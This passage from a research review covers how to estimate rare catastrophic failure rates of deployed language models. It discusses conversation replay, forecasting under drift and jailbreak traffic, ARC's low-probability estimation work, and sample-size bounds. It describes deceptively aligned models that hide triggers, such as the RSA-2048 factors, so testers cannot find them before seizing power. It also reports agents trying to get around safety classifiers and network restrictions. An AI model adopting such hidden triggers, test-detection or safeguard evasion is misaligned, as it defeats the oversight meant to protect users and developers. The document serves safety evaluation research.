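Replaying conversations also helps because models often recognise artificial tests and may behave differently in them. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with between 98.9% and 100% for six groups of conventional evaluations.

Agents are harder to replay because an agent's next step depends on files and websites that may have changed. Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. Given the original session, the code as it stood at the time and records of past tool responses, among other aids, the model imitated the tools so well that a model asked to pick out the real session was right only about half the time.

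Anthropic has also published figures from real use, though in less detail. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring of internal use caught attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, along with rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This rate covers only use inside the company. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary about the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, lists failure rates on a "destructive production eval" of 25.0% for Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. The last figure is uncertain, because another summary, *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, puts it at 0.3%. A rate of 25% is too high to describe ordinary coding sessions, so the test probably concentrates on risky situations. If so, it has more in common with the Challenging Prompts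 than with a use-weighted average, despite its name.

None of these studies comes close to measuring a catastrophe rate. OpenAI says the lowest failure rate its method can measure is about one in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that rate would still mean 12,500 failures a day. The average failure rate in the three-source example is about 17 times lower than that limit. Williams and colleagues suggest that oversampling riskier conversations and correcting for the bias could reach rarer failures, but they leave this to future work.

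### Drifting weights and attackers

Those who favour using the worst source reply that the weights can change. In the earlier example, the launch of a companion app raised the average seventyfold without any change in the model. Replayed conversations have the same weakness because they contain last month's mix of uses. They may also leave out whole sources. The ChatGPT sample excluded business accounts, conversations with attachments, coding sessions in OpenAI's Codex tool and all traffic from companies that build their own products on the model. One would expect many of the unusual personas and agents to come from those companies.

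Attackers cause a more serious problem, since they send more of whatever works. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of all messages comes from attackers using a jailbreak with success rate $p_{\text{att}}$, and that the rest of the traffic has an average failure rate of $p_{\text{avg}}$. The overall rate is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{avg}} + \varepsilon\, p_{\text{att}}.$$

With $p_{\text{avg}} = 2.89 \times 10^{-7}$ and a jailbreak that works half the time, the overall rate doubles once the attackers' share of messages, $\varepsilon$, reaches about $6 \times 10^{-7}$, or roughly 1,400 messages a day out of 2.5 billion. A use-weighted forecast would therefore need to predict that share to within a few parts in ten million. Past traffic is a poor guide because it shows which attacks people tried on the old model, and attackers in replayed traffic can't change tactics when the new model refuses.

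Supporters of use-weighting can answer that a developer can change the weights over time. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic, which could give a warning before the first failure. This seems reasonable when the risk builds up gradually, but it would do little against someone who arrives with a jailbreak that already works, and when the output is catastrophic, even one success is unacceptable. Capping how far each weight can grow is a compromise, but choosing the cap requires a forecast of how much usage will drift.

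### What evidence on drift would decide the matter

The disagreement is partly a factual one about how far and how fast traffic moves towards the sources with high failure rates. In the three-source example, the maximum is 346 times the average. If overestimates and underestimates are equally bad, the old average remains the better forecast until the true rate has risen about 19-fold, which is halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. That would require the persona source's share of traffic to grow from 0.1% to about 5%. A developer who considers underestimates much worse would switch to the maximum sooner.

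The best available measurements show much less movement than that. Williams and colleagues separated the effect of changed prompts from the effect of imperfect simulation by having GPT-5.4 answer both GPT-5.2's old conversations and its own. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error in any of the 20 categories would have been a factor of about 2.5. Most of the large error for calculator hacking came from the simulation, not from changes in what users asked. But these categories occurred between roughly 2 and 320 times in 100,000 replies, and the data covered a single product over a few months.

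Forecasts from older prompts are consistent with weights drifting slowly in established uses and quickly in new ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers supplied between April 2023 and May 2024. Despite the gap of two to three years, 95% of the resulting forecasts were within about a factor of 11 of current production rates. Williams and colleagues reported an average error of a factor of 2.44 for three recent models with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent OpenAI conversations. Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors, by a factor of about 37, in the six categories most closely connected with agents, which hardly existed when the WildChat conversations took place. Difficulty simulating tools may explain some of this error, and WildChat's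 volunteers may never have been typical users.

A more decisive study would run one fixed model on successive months of prompts from every product, including those of outside companies, so that only the traffic changed. It would report how each source's share of the traffic changed and whether the sources with the highest failure rates grew faster than the others. It would also need to measure much rarer failures than the present studies do, because a source too small to affect a failure rate of 10 in 100,000 can account for most of a rate of one in ten million.

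It would be useful to measure how quickly a type of attack prompt spreads after people learn that it works. If a published jailbreak typically grows from almost no use to one message in 10,000 before the developer blocks it, a forecast weighted by last month's use will be far too low, and the estimate from the worst source is safer to report. If developers usually block it while its share is still below one in ten million, the weighted average would barely change.

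## The case for one very wide distribution, and its critics

A list of sources covers only the uses somebody thought to include, and a traffic forecast covers mostly uses that have already occurred. The Alignment Research Center wants to avoid both limits with a single distribution wide enough to give some probability to any prompt the model might receive. The catastrophe rate on such a distribution would usually be far too small to measure by testing, so the Center hopes to estimate it from the model's internals, the numbers the model computes between prompt and answer.

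The Center treats a red team as a process that produces inputs from a distribution $D$. It wants to estimate the catastrophe rate of $D$, even when nobody can produce an example. A team whose attempts each have a $10^{-10}$ chance of success would probably find nothing in a million attempts, but the rate to estimate would still be $10^{-10}$.

This matters most for a model that is deceptively aligned, meaning it pretends to be harmless during training so that it can cause harm later. Such a model has to tell tests from real use and will probably make occasional mistakes. The Center argues that these mistakes would give it a higher catastrophe rate than a harmless model, even if they were too rare for a red team to see. The model could also act harmfully at random. If it did so with a probability of $10^{-10}$ per prompt, it would have a 99% chance of getting through 100 million training prompts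 without doing so, but at 2.5 billion messages a day it would act harmfully about once every four days.

### Two ways to widen a distribution

The Center suggests adding noise to the training inputs. Suppose that the noise replaces each token of a 100-token prompt with probability 1%, and picks the new token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. Any other 100-token prompt can now occur, but the probability of reaching one that differs in exactly $m$ places is about

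$$\left(\frac{0.01}{50{,}000}\right)^{m} \times 0.99^{\,100-m}.$$

The probability that the noise produces a particular prompt with three changed tokens is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$, and each further change lowers it by a factor of about five million. So the noise can produce any prompt of that length, but it gives very little probability to prompts far from the ones the testers started with.

With enough noise, $D$ becomes uniform over all possible inputs. It then contains every catastrophic prompt, but almost everything in it is gibberish. The Center warns that these catastrophic prompts may be unrealistic and may make up only a small fraction of those likely to occur in practice. The Center still thinks that making a model safer on random inputs might make the model somewhat safer in use.

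It also suggests using generators that produce realistic inputs, such as an AI system that edits training prompts or tries to write catastrophic ones from scratch. A generator turns random numbers into prompts, so it also defines a distribution. Hilton shows how this could work for the model that waits until 2032. Testers would struggle to write a fake 2032 news article that the model would treat as real, because it might detect that the named president is an unlikely choice. They could instead randomize the president's name and every other detail they are unsure of. Most of the resulting articles would look fake, but with enough randomization the distribution might include a few that the model treats as real.

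### Why the definition of catastrophe has to be demanding

Suppose every prompt contains a 12-digit code, drawn uniformly at random, and a model fails whenever the code is one particular number. Its failure rate is $10^{-12}$. Now suppose a harmless model gets confused once in a billion prompts and accidentally produces something that the catastrophe detector flags. The harmless model's rate is $10^{-9}$, so it looks a thousand times more dangerous than the model with the secret code.

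Widening the distribution makes this worse by adding confusing prompts and leaving less probability for each realistic trigger. Wu and Hilton accept that a distribution wide enough to cover deployment may need a definition of catastrophe so demanding that a model wouldn't meet it by accident. The Center expects such definitions to exist because catastrophic actions are complex. A model is unlikely to produce a working plan for a doomsday device by accident, but a deceptive model might do so deliberately.

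A strict definition also has a drawback, because the estimate then covers fewer kinds of failure. Many harmful answers, such as an insult or bad medical advice, are easy to produce by accident. The method therefore suits rare, deliberate and complex actions much better than the ordinary failures that OpenAI measures by replaying conversations.

### Reading a tiny probability from the model's internals

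A billion random prompts would have only a one in a thousand chance of containing the secret code. But suppose that the model has 12 internal components, each of which checks one digit, and that it fails only when all 12 report a match. Each component reports a match on a tenth of the prompts, which a few thousand samples are enough to confirm. Because the distribution draws the digits independently, the failure rate is the product

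$$\left(\frac{1}{10}\right)^{12} = 10^{-12}.$$

Getting this estimate doesn't require finding the code. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* applies the same reasoning to a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is $10^{-18}$, so measuring it directly would take about $10^{18}$ samples, while measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million.

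The components of real networks aren't labelled, and they may not be independent. A model could also run its check on a hash of the code, a string of bits that is easy to compute from the code but very hard to reverse. If the model fails whenever a 40-bit hash equals a stored value, no component corresponds to a single digit. Treating the hash as random still gives a sensible estimate of $2^{-40}$, or about $9 \times 10^{-13}$, even though the true rate depends on how many of the $10^{12}$ codes match, which could be none, one or several.

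The Center acknowledges that computing such probabilities accurately is infeasible in general. It aims only for estimates good enough to reveal a model that would act catastrophically on purpose.

### What the first experiments found

Wu and Hilton tested methods of this kind on small language models with one, two and four layers, using eight input distributions. The "catastrophe" was the model ranking an arbitrary token first. They chose target tokens with true probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ and gave each method the equivalent of $2^{16}$ (65,536) runs of the model, which is too few for plain sampling to measure such rates.

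Two of their four methods use importance sampling. The tester draws prompts from a different distribution $Q$, which makes the rare output more common, and corrects for the change by weighting each prompt:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[C(M(x))=1] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\!\left[\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}\,C(M(x))\right].$$

If a failing prompt is a million times as likely under $Q$ as under $D$, it counts as a millionth of a failure. The equation holds as long as $Q$ can produce every failing prompt that $D$ can, but a poor choice of $Q$ gives unreliable estimates. Hilton explains that $Q$ should cover the failing prompts broadly. If $Q$ concentrates on a few, the occasional prompt from outside that group gets a very large weight.

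Both methods choose $Q$ using gradients, which measure how the model's output responds to small changes in the input. One increases the probability of each token according to how much that token seems to raise the chance of the target output. The other takes a random walk through prompts, repeatedly swapping tokens and favouring swaps that seem likely to raise that chance.

The remaining two methods use what the Alignment Research Center calls activation extrapolation. They run the model on ordinary prompts, record its activations (the internal numbers) just before it chooses a token, and extrapolate from these to rarer cases. The simpler method fits a bell curve to the activations. Hilton reports that it described typical activations but not the extremes, which are what matter here.

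The better method, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each recorded activation into two parts. One part, $a$, lies along a single direction associated with the target token, and the other, $b$, contains everything else. From $n$ prompts the method gets $n$ of each and considers every pairing:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\big\{(i,j) : a^{(i)} + b^{(j)} \text{ makes the target token rank first}\big\}.$$

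With $n = 65{,}536$ there are about 4.3 billion combinations, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one by one. The method assumes the two parts are independent but, as Parulekar and Liu point out, ensures only that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. If an extreme $a$ never occurs together with the $b$ that would complete the trigger, the method counts combinations that no prompt produces.

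Importance sampling came first, quadratic logit decomposition second, and plain sampling and the bell curve last. The ranking varied between input distributions, though, and Hilton notes that some were much harder than others. He concludes that methods which search for failing inputs are currently ahead of those that analyse internals. This is a poor result for the programme, which needs estimates where searching fails. For example, a gradient can guide a search towards a code that the model checks digit by digit, but not towards one that it checks with a good hash function.

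The scoring also affected the result. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$ is

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high, so it penalizes underestimates, which are falsely reassuring, more heavily. It is infinite for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu found that importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens because it never found a prompt that triggered them. Wu and Hilton had dealt with this by adjusting the estimates with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities. A developer estimating the risk of a real catastrophe wouldn't have those probabilities, so the scores may make the methods look more usable than they are.

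The experiments also provide little evidence about wide distributions of realistic prompts. The models had only about a million parameters, and Hilton says that the distributions drew the token at each position independently, so the prompts could have little of the structure of real text.

### Later work on estimation

Parulekar and Liu propose a method that approaches the rare event in stages. It starts with a set of activations, discards those furthest from producing the target token, copies the rest, and varies the copies slightly before repeating. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each stage. If each stage keeps a tenth, nine stages reach a probability of $10^{-9}$.

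Under a loss that treats overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. Under a loss that penalizes underestimates heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that people auditing catastrophic risks may prefer to overestimate. Their method has its own source of bias because it draws activations from a distribution fitted to the observed ones, and the fit may be worst at the extremes.

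Other recent papers deal with longer outputs from a model that picks its words partly at random. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers and periodically shift computation to the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end in the rare event. They judge this from the model's internal representations, and report more efficient and reliable estimates on safety tasks, including with large modern models.

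*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains why training a separate model to make that judgement is difficult. If the event has probability $\mu$, ordinary sampling produces only about one example per $1/\mu$ attempts, which leaves almost nothing to train on. Both papers bring estimation closer to the answers people worry about. But they mainly address the randomness in a model's output, and estimating that better doesn't help a tester choose a range of prompts wide enough to include an unknown trigger.

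The Alignment Research Center itself has turned to simpler networks and more theory. Its guiding conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that whenever random sampling can estimate some property of a network, a "mechanistic" method can do so at least as accurately in similar computing time, if it is also given a suitable explanation of the network's structure. A mechanistic method must deduce the answer from how the network works and may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. The explanation would be a formal object for an algorithm to read, possibly as large as the network and incomprehensible to people.

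*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest success so far. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and applies a fixed function to the result. The method first describes the input distribution by its cumulants, statistics that include the mean, the variance and more complex relationships between several variables. It then approximates how each layer changes these cumulants, without running any input through the network.

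For a network of width $n$ and fixed depth, they prove that the best version takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a typical error of $\varepsilon$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling. The proof assumes that the error target is small enough and that the fixed functions are polynomials.

Another test covered rare events, in networks of width 256 with four hidden layers. With about as much arithmetic as the new method used, sampling could process 5,695 inputs, which makes it useless for probabilities below about $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$. The new method had a relative error of under 30% at probabilities a hundred times smaller than that. It beat all the alternatives down to probabilities of around $2 \times 10^{-8}$, nearly 10,000 times smaller than sampling's limit.

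These networks had random weights, though, and their inputs were random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Wu and colleagues list trained networks and real input data among the open problems. A language model is a trained network that takes real data, and training gives its weights structure that the method ignores. Depth was also a problem. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version they tried did worse than sampling, although their theory predicts that it would do better than sampling again in a wider network.

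Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives one researcher's account of what is missing. The Center wants to watch a model during training, record each piece of structure as it forms, and feed the record to the estimator. According to the account, its researchers don't fully understand any non-trivial example of this step. They have also spent very little time on real input distributions, though the researcher thinks the problem now breaks down into specific technical questions. As of October 2026, the programme has a promising result for untrained networks but no method that can certify a deployed language model.

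### Training against the estimate

An estimate could be useful in training even if nobody trusted its exact value. In ordinary adversarial training, an attacker looks for prompts that make the model fail and the developer trains the model to handle them. Relaxed adversarial training lets the attacker propose something less specific. In the version that Alignment Research Center describes, the attacker proposes a distribution and the developer trains the model to lower the estimated catastrophe rate on it:

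$$\min_{M}\ \max_{D}\ \Pr_{x \sim D}[C(M(x)) = 1].$$

Group DRO has the same form, but its attacker can only choose listed sources or mixtures of them, while the attacker here can invent new distributions. An attacker who knew a failing prompt would propose a distribution that always produces it, so the relaxation is valuable when no such prompt is known. In Hilton's example, the estimator might reveal that the model acts catastrophically when three internal checks all pass, one of which concerns the president's name. Training could then remove that behaviour before anyone had written an article that passes all three.

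Wu and colleagues point out that ordinary training may never sample a dangerous event and so may do nothing to prevent it, whereas an analytic estimate includes the event from the start. They tried training with such estimates by teaching a tiny network to imitate another tiny random network. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than the usual method, perhaps because their estimates are reliable only for random weights and training makes the weights less random.

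Training a model against a risk estimate rewards any change that lowers the estimate, including changes that make the estimator wrong while leaving the model just as dangerous. The Center recognises that its estimator must withstand this pressure. Cryptographers generally believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights were scrambled this way, no analysis of the finished model would work, which is one reason the Center wants to observe the training process. *Competing with sampling* accepts an explanation that takes as long to build as the model takes to train, which would double the cost of producing the model.

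### Correlations that the model doesn't contain

Critics of the programme, among them a former member of the Center's staff, doubt that an analysis of the model can produce a realistic failure rate. Suppose that a model fails on prompts that are insulting, false and irrelevant all at once, and that each feature appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the features are independent, the failure rate is

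$$\left(\frac{2}{10{,}000}\right)^3 = 8 \times 10^{-12}.$$

But people who write insulting prompts may also be more likely to write false and irrelevant ones. If the three features always occur together, the rate is $2 \times 10^{-4}$, which is 25 million times higher than if they were independent. This difference depends on how people write prompts, and it may not be possible to infer it from the model's weights.

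The Center has a partial answer. It accepts that testers have to learn from data how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice, and it sees no danger in this because nothing has shaped the world's prompts to mislead the testers. Training may have shaped the model to look safe, so testers could estimate the input distribution from samples and reserve the mechanistic analysis for the model.

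This works if the correlation is strong enough to appear in the data. In the extreme case above, the testers would see all three features together in the same two prompts. But if the true joint rate were $10^{-7}$, which is still 12,500 times the independent estimate, a sample of 10,000 prompts would almost certainly contain no prompt with all three. To estimate that rate, the testers would need a model of how people write that is accurate even for combinations absent from the sample. A use-weighted forecast of rare failures has the same problem, and analysing the language model's internals doesn't remove it.

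The critics also doubt that anyone can write down a suitable distribution. Each prompt has to look real, and the distribution has to make a catastrophe reasonably likely even though the attacker can't name one prompt that causes it. One questioner raised a similar concern, asking Hilton how testers would find a distribution that contains triggers. Hilton suggested randomizing the uncertain details, which helps if the testers already suspect that the model's behavior depends on the date, but helps less if they have no idea what the trigger concerns. Another questioner asked why the catastrophe rate on an ordinary distribution should be evidence about the rate on an adversarial one. Hilton said that all adversarial training has this problem, and he wasn't sure that he had given a good answer.

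Agents make the task harder still, as they do for replayed conversations, because the estimator has to predict the contents of web pages as well as the prompt. Hilton agrees that a practical method would have to handle long interactions and outside programs, and calls this "kind of scarily ambitious". Even a short text answer can arrive at a given harmful sentence in an enormous number of ways, and the critics see no sign that anyone could reliably add up the probabilities of all of them.

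### A trigger that testers can't generate

A deceptive model could also choose a trigger that no practical generator would hit. Paul Christiano, who founded the Center, gave the example of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody is known to have found. A model could behave perfectly until a prompt contains the two primes, then attempt to seize power. It could check them with one multiplication, and it could expect people to find them once computers are powerful enough.

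Testers can't include the primes in a prompt because they don't know them. A generator could write random numbers of the right length, but a random 1,024-bit number has a probability of only about $2 \times 10^{-308}$ of being one of the two primes. The distribution would cover the trigger, but its true catastrophe rate would be so close to zero that any error in the estimator would be far larger. Training against the estimate probably wouldn't change the plan. The low rate would also give no assurance about deployment, where the primes might one day appear in the news and then in thousands of prompts.

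Hilton offers a way around some cryptographic triggers. A tester might define a distribution by a property that all its prompts share, such as a hash that begins with a long string of zeros, without being able to produce any of them. The tester could likewise define the set of prompts that contain the correct factors of RSA-2048, and a good enough estimator might detect that the model's check succeeds on all of them. But the tester has to guess that the model checks for these factors, or find the check in its weights.

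The Center concedes that a deceptive model might wait for an input that testers can't foresee or produce. Its examples include a cryptographic puzzle and a trigger based on a prediction about the future that the model derives from obscure sociological principles. The second would be harder to handle than RSA-2048, because it might have no short mathematical definition.

### Knowing as much as the model knows

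In reply, the Center instead requires the estimator to understand the input distribution "as well as the AI system" does. Suppose a model checks its inputs for the factors of RSA-2048 because it gives them a 50% chance of appearing within its lifetime. The estimator should use that probability and report a substantial risk, however unlikely a random generator is to produce the factors.

The Center explains where this information might come from with an example from logic. Imagine a formula made of 100 conditions, each of which holds for seven eighths of all possible inputs. If somebody picked the formula at random, a reasonable estimate of the share of inputs that satisfy every condition is

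$$\left(\frac{7}{8}\right)^{100} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-6}.$$

If someone instead picked the formula because many inputs satisfy it, this estimate could be far too low. But the selection process must have used information about the formula. Training selects a model's weights in a similar way. The Center hopes to run a second process alongside training, which would start from the estimate for a random network and revise it using all the information that went into the trained network.

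The critics reply that the phrase "what the model knows" is too vague to support this argument. It could refer to everything training has built into the weights, including regularities the model never represents as a belief. Nobody has explained how to identify that knowledge or tell when an estimator has captured all of it. The standard may also be too low to be useful for ordinary misbehaviour, because a model that reacts badly to a strange kind of prompt may contain no information about how often people will send one.

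Alternatively, the phrase could refer to a belief that the model uses when it plans, such as its estimate of when someone will factor RSA-2048. This meaning is easier to understand, and a tester who could read the belief would learn a great deal. But the critics see this as the older problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to find out what a model believes when it doesn't disclose it. The belief might be present on a single occasion when the model thinks about its strategy, and it isn't clear why following a wide distribution of prompts through the network's layers would help anyone read it.

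The Center agrees that the two problems are closely related and doesn't claim to have solved either. It has also proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which would check during use whether an output looks good for the normal reasons. This wouldn't require foreseeing the trigger, because the check would run when the trigger arrived. But according to *A Mike's-Eye View*, nobody has yet turned the idea into a precise conjecture.

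## How many samples a separate bound for each source takes

No method can yet estimate a tiny failure rate from a deployed model's internals, so a developer who wants a guarantee has to sample. Given a list of sources, testers can draw prompts from each one and use textbook statistics to bound the model's failure rate on it, but it is less clear whether they can run enough prompts.

### What a clean test proves

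Suppose that testers draw $n$ prompts independently from a source with failure rate $p$, and the model never fails. The probability of such a clean test is

$$(1-p)^n \le e^{-pn}.$$

The testers choose an error probability $\delta$ that they can tolerate, often 5%, and look for the value of $p$ at which a clean test would be that unlikely. Setting $e^{-pn} = \delta$ gives the bound

$$p \le \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

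With $\delta = 0.05$ the numerator is about 3, so statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 clean prompts, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $3 \times 10^{-4}$. To bound the rate at one in a million, they need 3 million clean prompts. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean.

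The bound holds however the model works, even if the model is deceptive, as long as the prompts are independent draws from the source and the catastrophe detector makes no mistakes.

If the model fails during the test, the test still gives a bound, but a weaker one. At 95% confidence, one failure raises the numerator from 3.0 to about 4.7, and five failures raise it to about 10.5. The testers have to fix $n$ in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer applies if they keep drawing prompts until the result looks good enough.

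### The price of a longer list

With $K$ sources, the testers have $K$ chances to be wrong. To keep the probability of any error below $\delta$, they can allow each source an error probability of $\delta/K$. Each clean source then has the bound

$$p_k \le \frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{n}.$$

For 50 sources and a target of $10^{-6}$, the numerator is $\ln(1{,}000) \approx 6.9$, so each source needs about 6.9 million prompts, for a total of about 345 million.

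The correction adds relatively few prompts per source, because it grows only with the logarithm of $K$. Most of the extra prompts come from testing every source separately. The earlier example's 400 combinations of persona, language and tool access would take 3.6 billion prompts.

The developer can skip the correction if it reports only the maximum. Let $u_k$ be an ordinary 95% upper bound for source $k$, and let source $j$ be the worst, so that $p_j = p_{\max}$. The largest $u_k$ can fall below $p_{\max}$ only if $u_j$ falls below $p_j$, which has a probability of at most 5% however many sources there are. The developer needs the correction when all the bounds must hold at once, for example when it publishes a bound for every source or uses the bounds to calculate a worst case with capped weights.

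| Sources | Prompts per source, all bounds at once | Total, all bounds at once | Total, maximum only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 million | 3.0 million | 3.0 million |
| 50 | 6.9 million | 345 million | 150 million |
| 400 | 9.0 million | 3.6 billion | 1.2 billion |

These totals assume that none of the 50 sources produces a failure. A model with a failure rate of $10^{-7}$ on every source, a tenth of the target, would almost never meet that condition, because it would produce about 15 failures in 150 million prompts. If the testers allow up to five failures per source, this model would pass about 96% of the time, but they would need 10.5 million prompts per source, or 525 million in all.

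A company with ChatGPT's traffic could conceivably run a few hundred million test prompts, though at great expense. But with that much traffic, one failure in a million is still too many. Lowering the target to $10^{-9}$ multiplies the number of test prompts needed by a thousand, from 345 million to 345 billion, which is as many as ChatGPT users send in about 138 days.

Someone also has to check the detector's alarms. If the detector wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, then 345 million prompts produce 34,500 false alarms.

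### Why the highest observed rate misleads

If a developer skips the bounds and reports the highest failure rate seen in testing, the result overstates the true maximum on average. Suppose 50 sources all have a true failure rate of one in a thousand, and each is tested with 1,000 prompts. The expected number of failures is one per source, but the source with the most failures has about 3.8 on average, so the reported maximum would be nearly four times too high.

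The same bias affects research on fairness, where analysts compare a model's performance across groups of people. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) finds that summaries of the differences between groups exaggerate those differences, especially when some groups are small. Groups defined by a combination of attributes often contain very few people, sometimes only one. Defining prompt sources by combinations of persona, language and tool would cause the same problem.

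Rare failures also make the result erratic. Suppose each of the 50 sources has a true failure rate of $10^{-6}$ and the testers draw 10,000 prompts from each. They have a 61% chance of seeing no failures and reporting a maximum rate of zero. Otherwise they report at least one in 10,000, which is at least 100 times the true rate.

Retesting the apparent worst source on fresh prompts removes the bias from that source's estimate. But if the source ranked worst only by luck, the new estimate will be below the true maximum. Computing an upper bound for every source avoids both errors, and the table shows how many samples this takes.

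### Sampling more where failures appear

Testers can decide as they go how many prompts to give each source. Researchers in multi-distribution learning theory study how many samples this saves. Their usual goal is to train one model that does well on $k$ sources, and the number of samples needed depends on $d$, the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of available models is.

*Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025) gives the known results for the case in which some available model makes no errors on any source. To get the error on every source below $\varepsilon$, a learner who fixes the sampling plan in advance needs at least about $dk/\varepsilon$ examples. A learner who adapts needs about

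$$\frac{d+k}{\varepsilon},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. With $d = 1{,}000$, 50 sources and an error of 1%, that is roughly 105,000 examples instead of 5 million. The saving arises because the sources share most of what the model has to learn. The learner can train on a mixture, check each source with a small sample, and collect more data only where the model still does badly.

If no perfect model is available, learning takes more examples. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that needs about $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ examples, which matches the best-known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ is only 10,000 at an error of 1%, but it is a trillion at an error of one in a million.

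Nguyen and colleagues further reduce the number of samples needed when only a few groups account for most of the risk. Their algorithm draws a preliminary sample from every group, estimates which groups are currently the riskiest, and takes the rest of its samples from those. If at most $\beta$ groups are ever clearly worse than the others, $\beta$ replaces the total number of groups in the largest term of the sample count. But in the versions with a fixed preliminary sample, the size of that sample grows with $1/\lambda^2$, where $\lambda$ is the gap in risk between the bad groups and the rest. If the bad groups have a catastrophe rate of $10^{-4}$ and the rest have a rate of $10^{-6}$, $\lambda$ is about $10^{-4}$ and $1/\lambda^2$ is about 100 million. This analysis wasn't designed for rare events, and one that was might require fewer samples.

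Adaptive sampling helps much less when the goal is only to test a finished model, because a clean result on one source implies nothing about another. To certify that all 50 sources are below $10^{-6}$, testers need about 3 million clean prompts from each, regardless of the order in which they draw them.

Adaptivity does help to show that a model misses the target. Suppose one of the 50 sources has a failure rate of $10^{-4}$ and the others never fail. Testers who take prompts from each source in turn will see the first failure after about 500,000 prompts on average. If they then concentrate on the source that failed, they will see a second failure after about 10,000 more, instead of another 500,000. Two failures are usually enough to show that the source misses the target, because a source that met it would have less than a one in a thousand chance of producing two in its first 45,000 prompts.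 That chance is small enough even after correcting for 50 sources.

Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, prove that this asymmetry is general. In their setting, a tester samples from several distributions to decide whether the lowest average is below a threshold. The lowest success rate corresponds to the highest failure rate. The best way to sample depends heavily on which answer is true, and two standard strategies each suit only one answer. They propose a third, Murphy sampling, and prove that it is optimal in both cases. It would help a developer reject an unsafe model quickly, but to accept a safe model, the developer still has to show that it passes the test for every source.

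### Making harmful answers more common

Another way to save samples is to make the failure more frequent and then correct the estimate for the change. Wu and Hilton's importance sampling does this by changing the prompts, while Angell and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and change the model that answers it.

The researchers start with an open model and find its refusal direction, a pattern in the internal activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Partly removing this pattern gives an unsafe version of the model that refuses less often. They sample answers from the unsafe version, and a judge model marks which ones are harmful. They then weight the harmful answers the way Wu and Hilton weight prompts. Each answer's weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. This gives an unbiased estimate of the original model's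 harm probability.

To keep the weights from varying too much, the researchers blend the unsafe model's word probabilities with the original's and can switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They tune the amount of steering, the blend and the switching point on a tenth of the queries.

For 313 harmful requests and five models, 1,000 answers from the modified model gave estimates that mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. Overall, Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They say 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability around $10^{-4}$. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would have about a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer.

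The agreement is evidence only about fairly common failures, because 10,000 ordinary answers can't check an estimate of $10^{-8}$. The comparison also left out queries with no harmful answer among the 10,000. And the method can miss harm completely. For the question about making someone feel inferior, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was zero, although a rewording of it had an estimated harm probability of 14%. A model that samples its words at random gives every possible answer some probability, so the true figure for the original wording can't be zero.

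An unbiased estimate also isn't an upper bound. If no answer can have a weight above $W$, the modified model must produce harmful answers at a rate of at least $p/W$. After $n$ harmless answers, the rigorous bound is

$$p \le \frac{W \ln(1/\delta)}{n},$$

which is $W$ times worse than the bound from ordinary sampling. If the blend is half and half and the switch comes after 10 tokens, $W$ can be as large as $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. With 1,000 harmless answers the bound would then be about 3, which is useless for a probability. Importance sampling can make an estimate much more accurate on average without making it any easier to guarantee.

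The estimate also covers only the model's random answers to one query, so to get a source's failure rate, the testers have to average over queries drawn from that source. This works well if the risk is spread evenly over the source's prompts. If the risk comes from a trigger in one prompt in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it, and estimating the other prompts' risk carefully won't reveal it. Taking the highest of several such averages would also bring back the bias described above.

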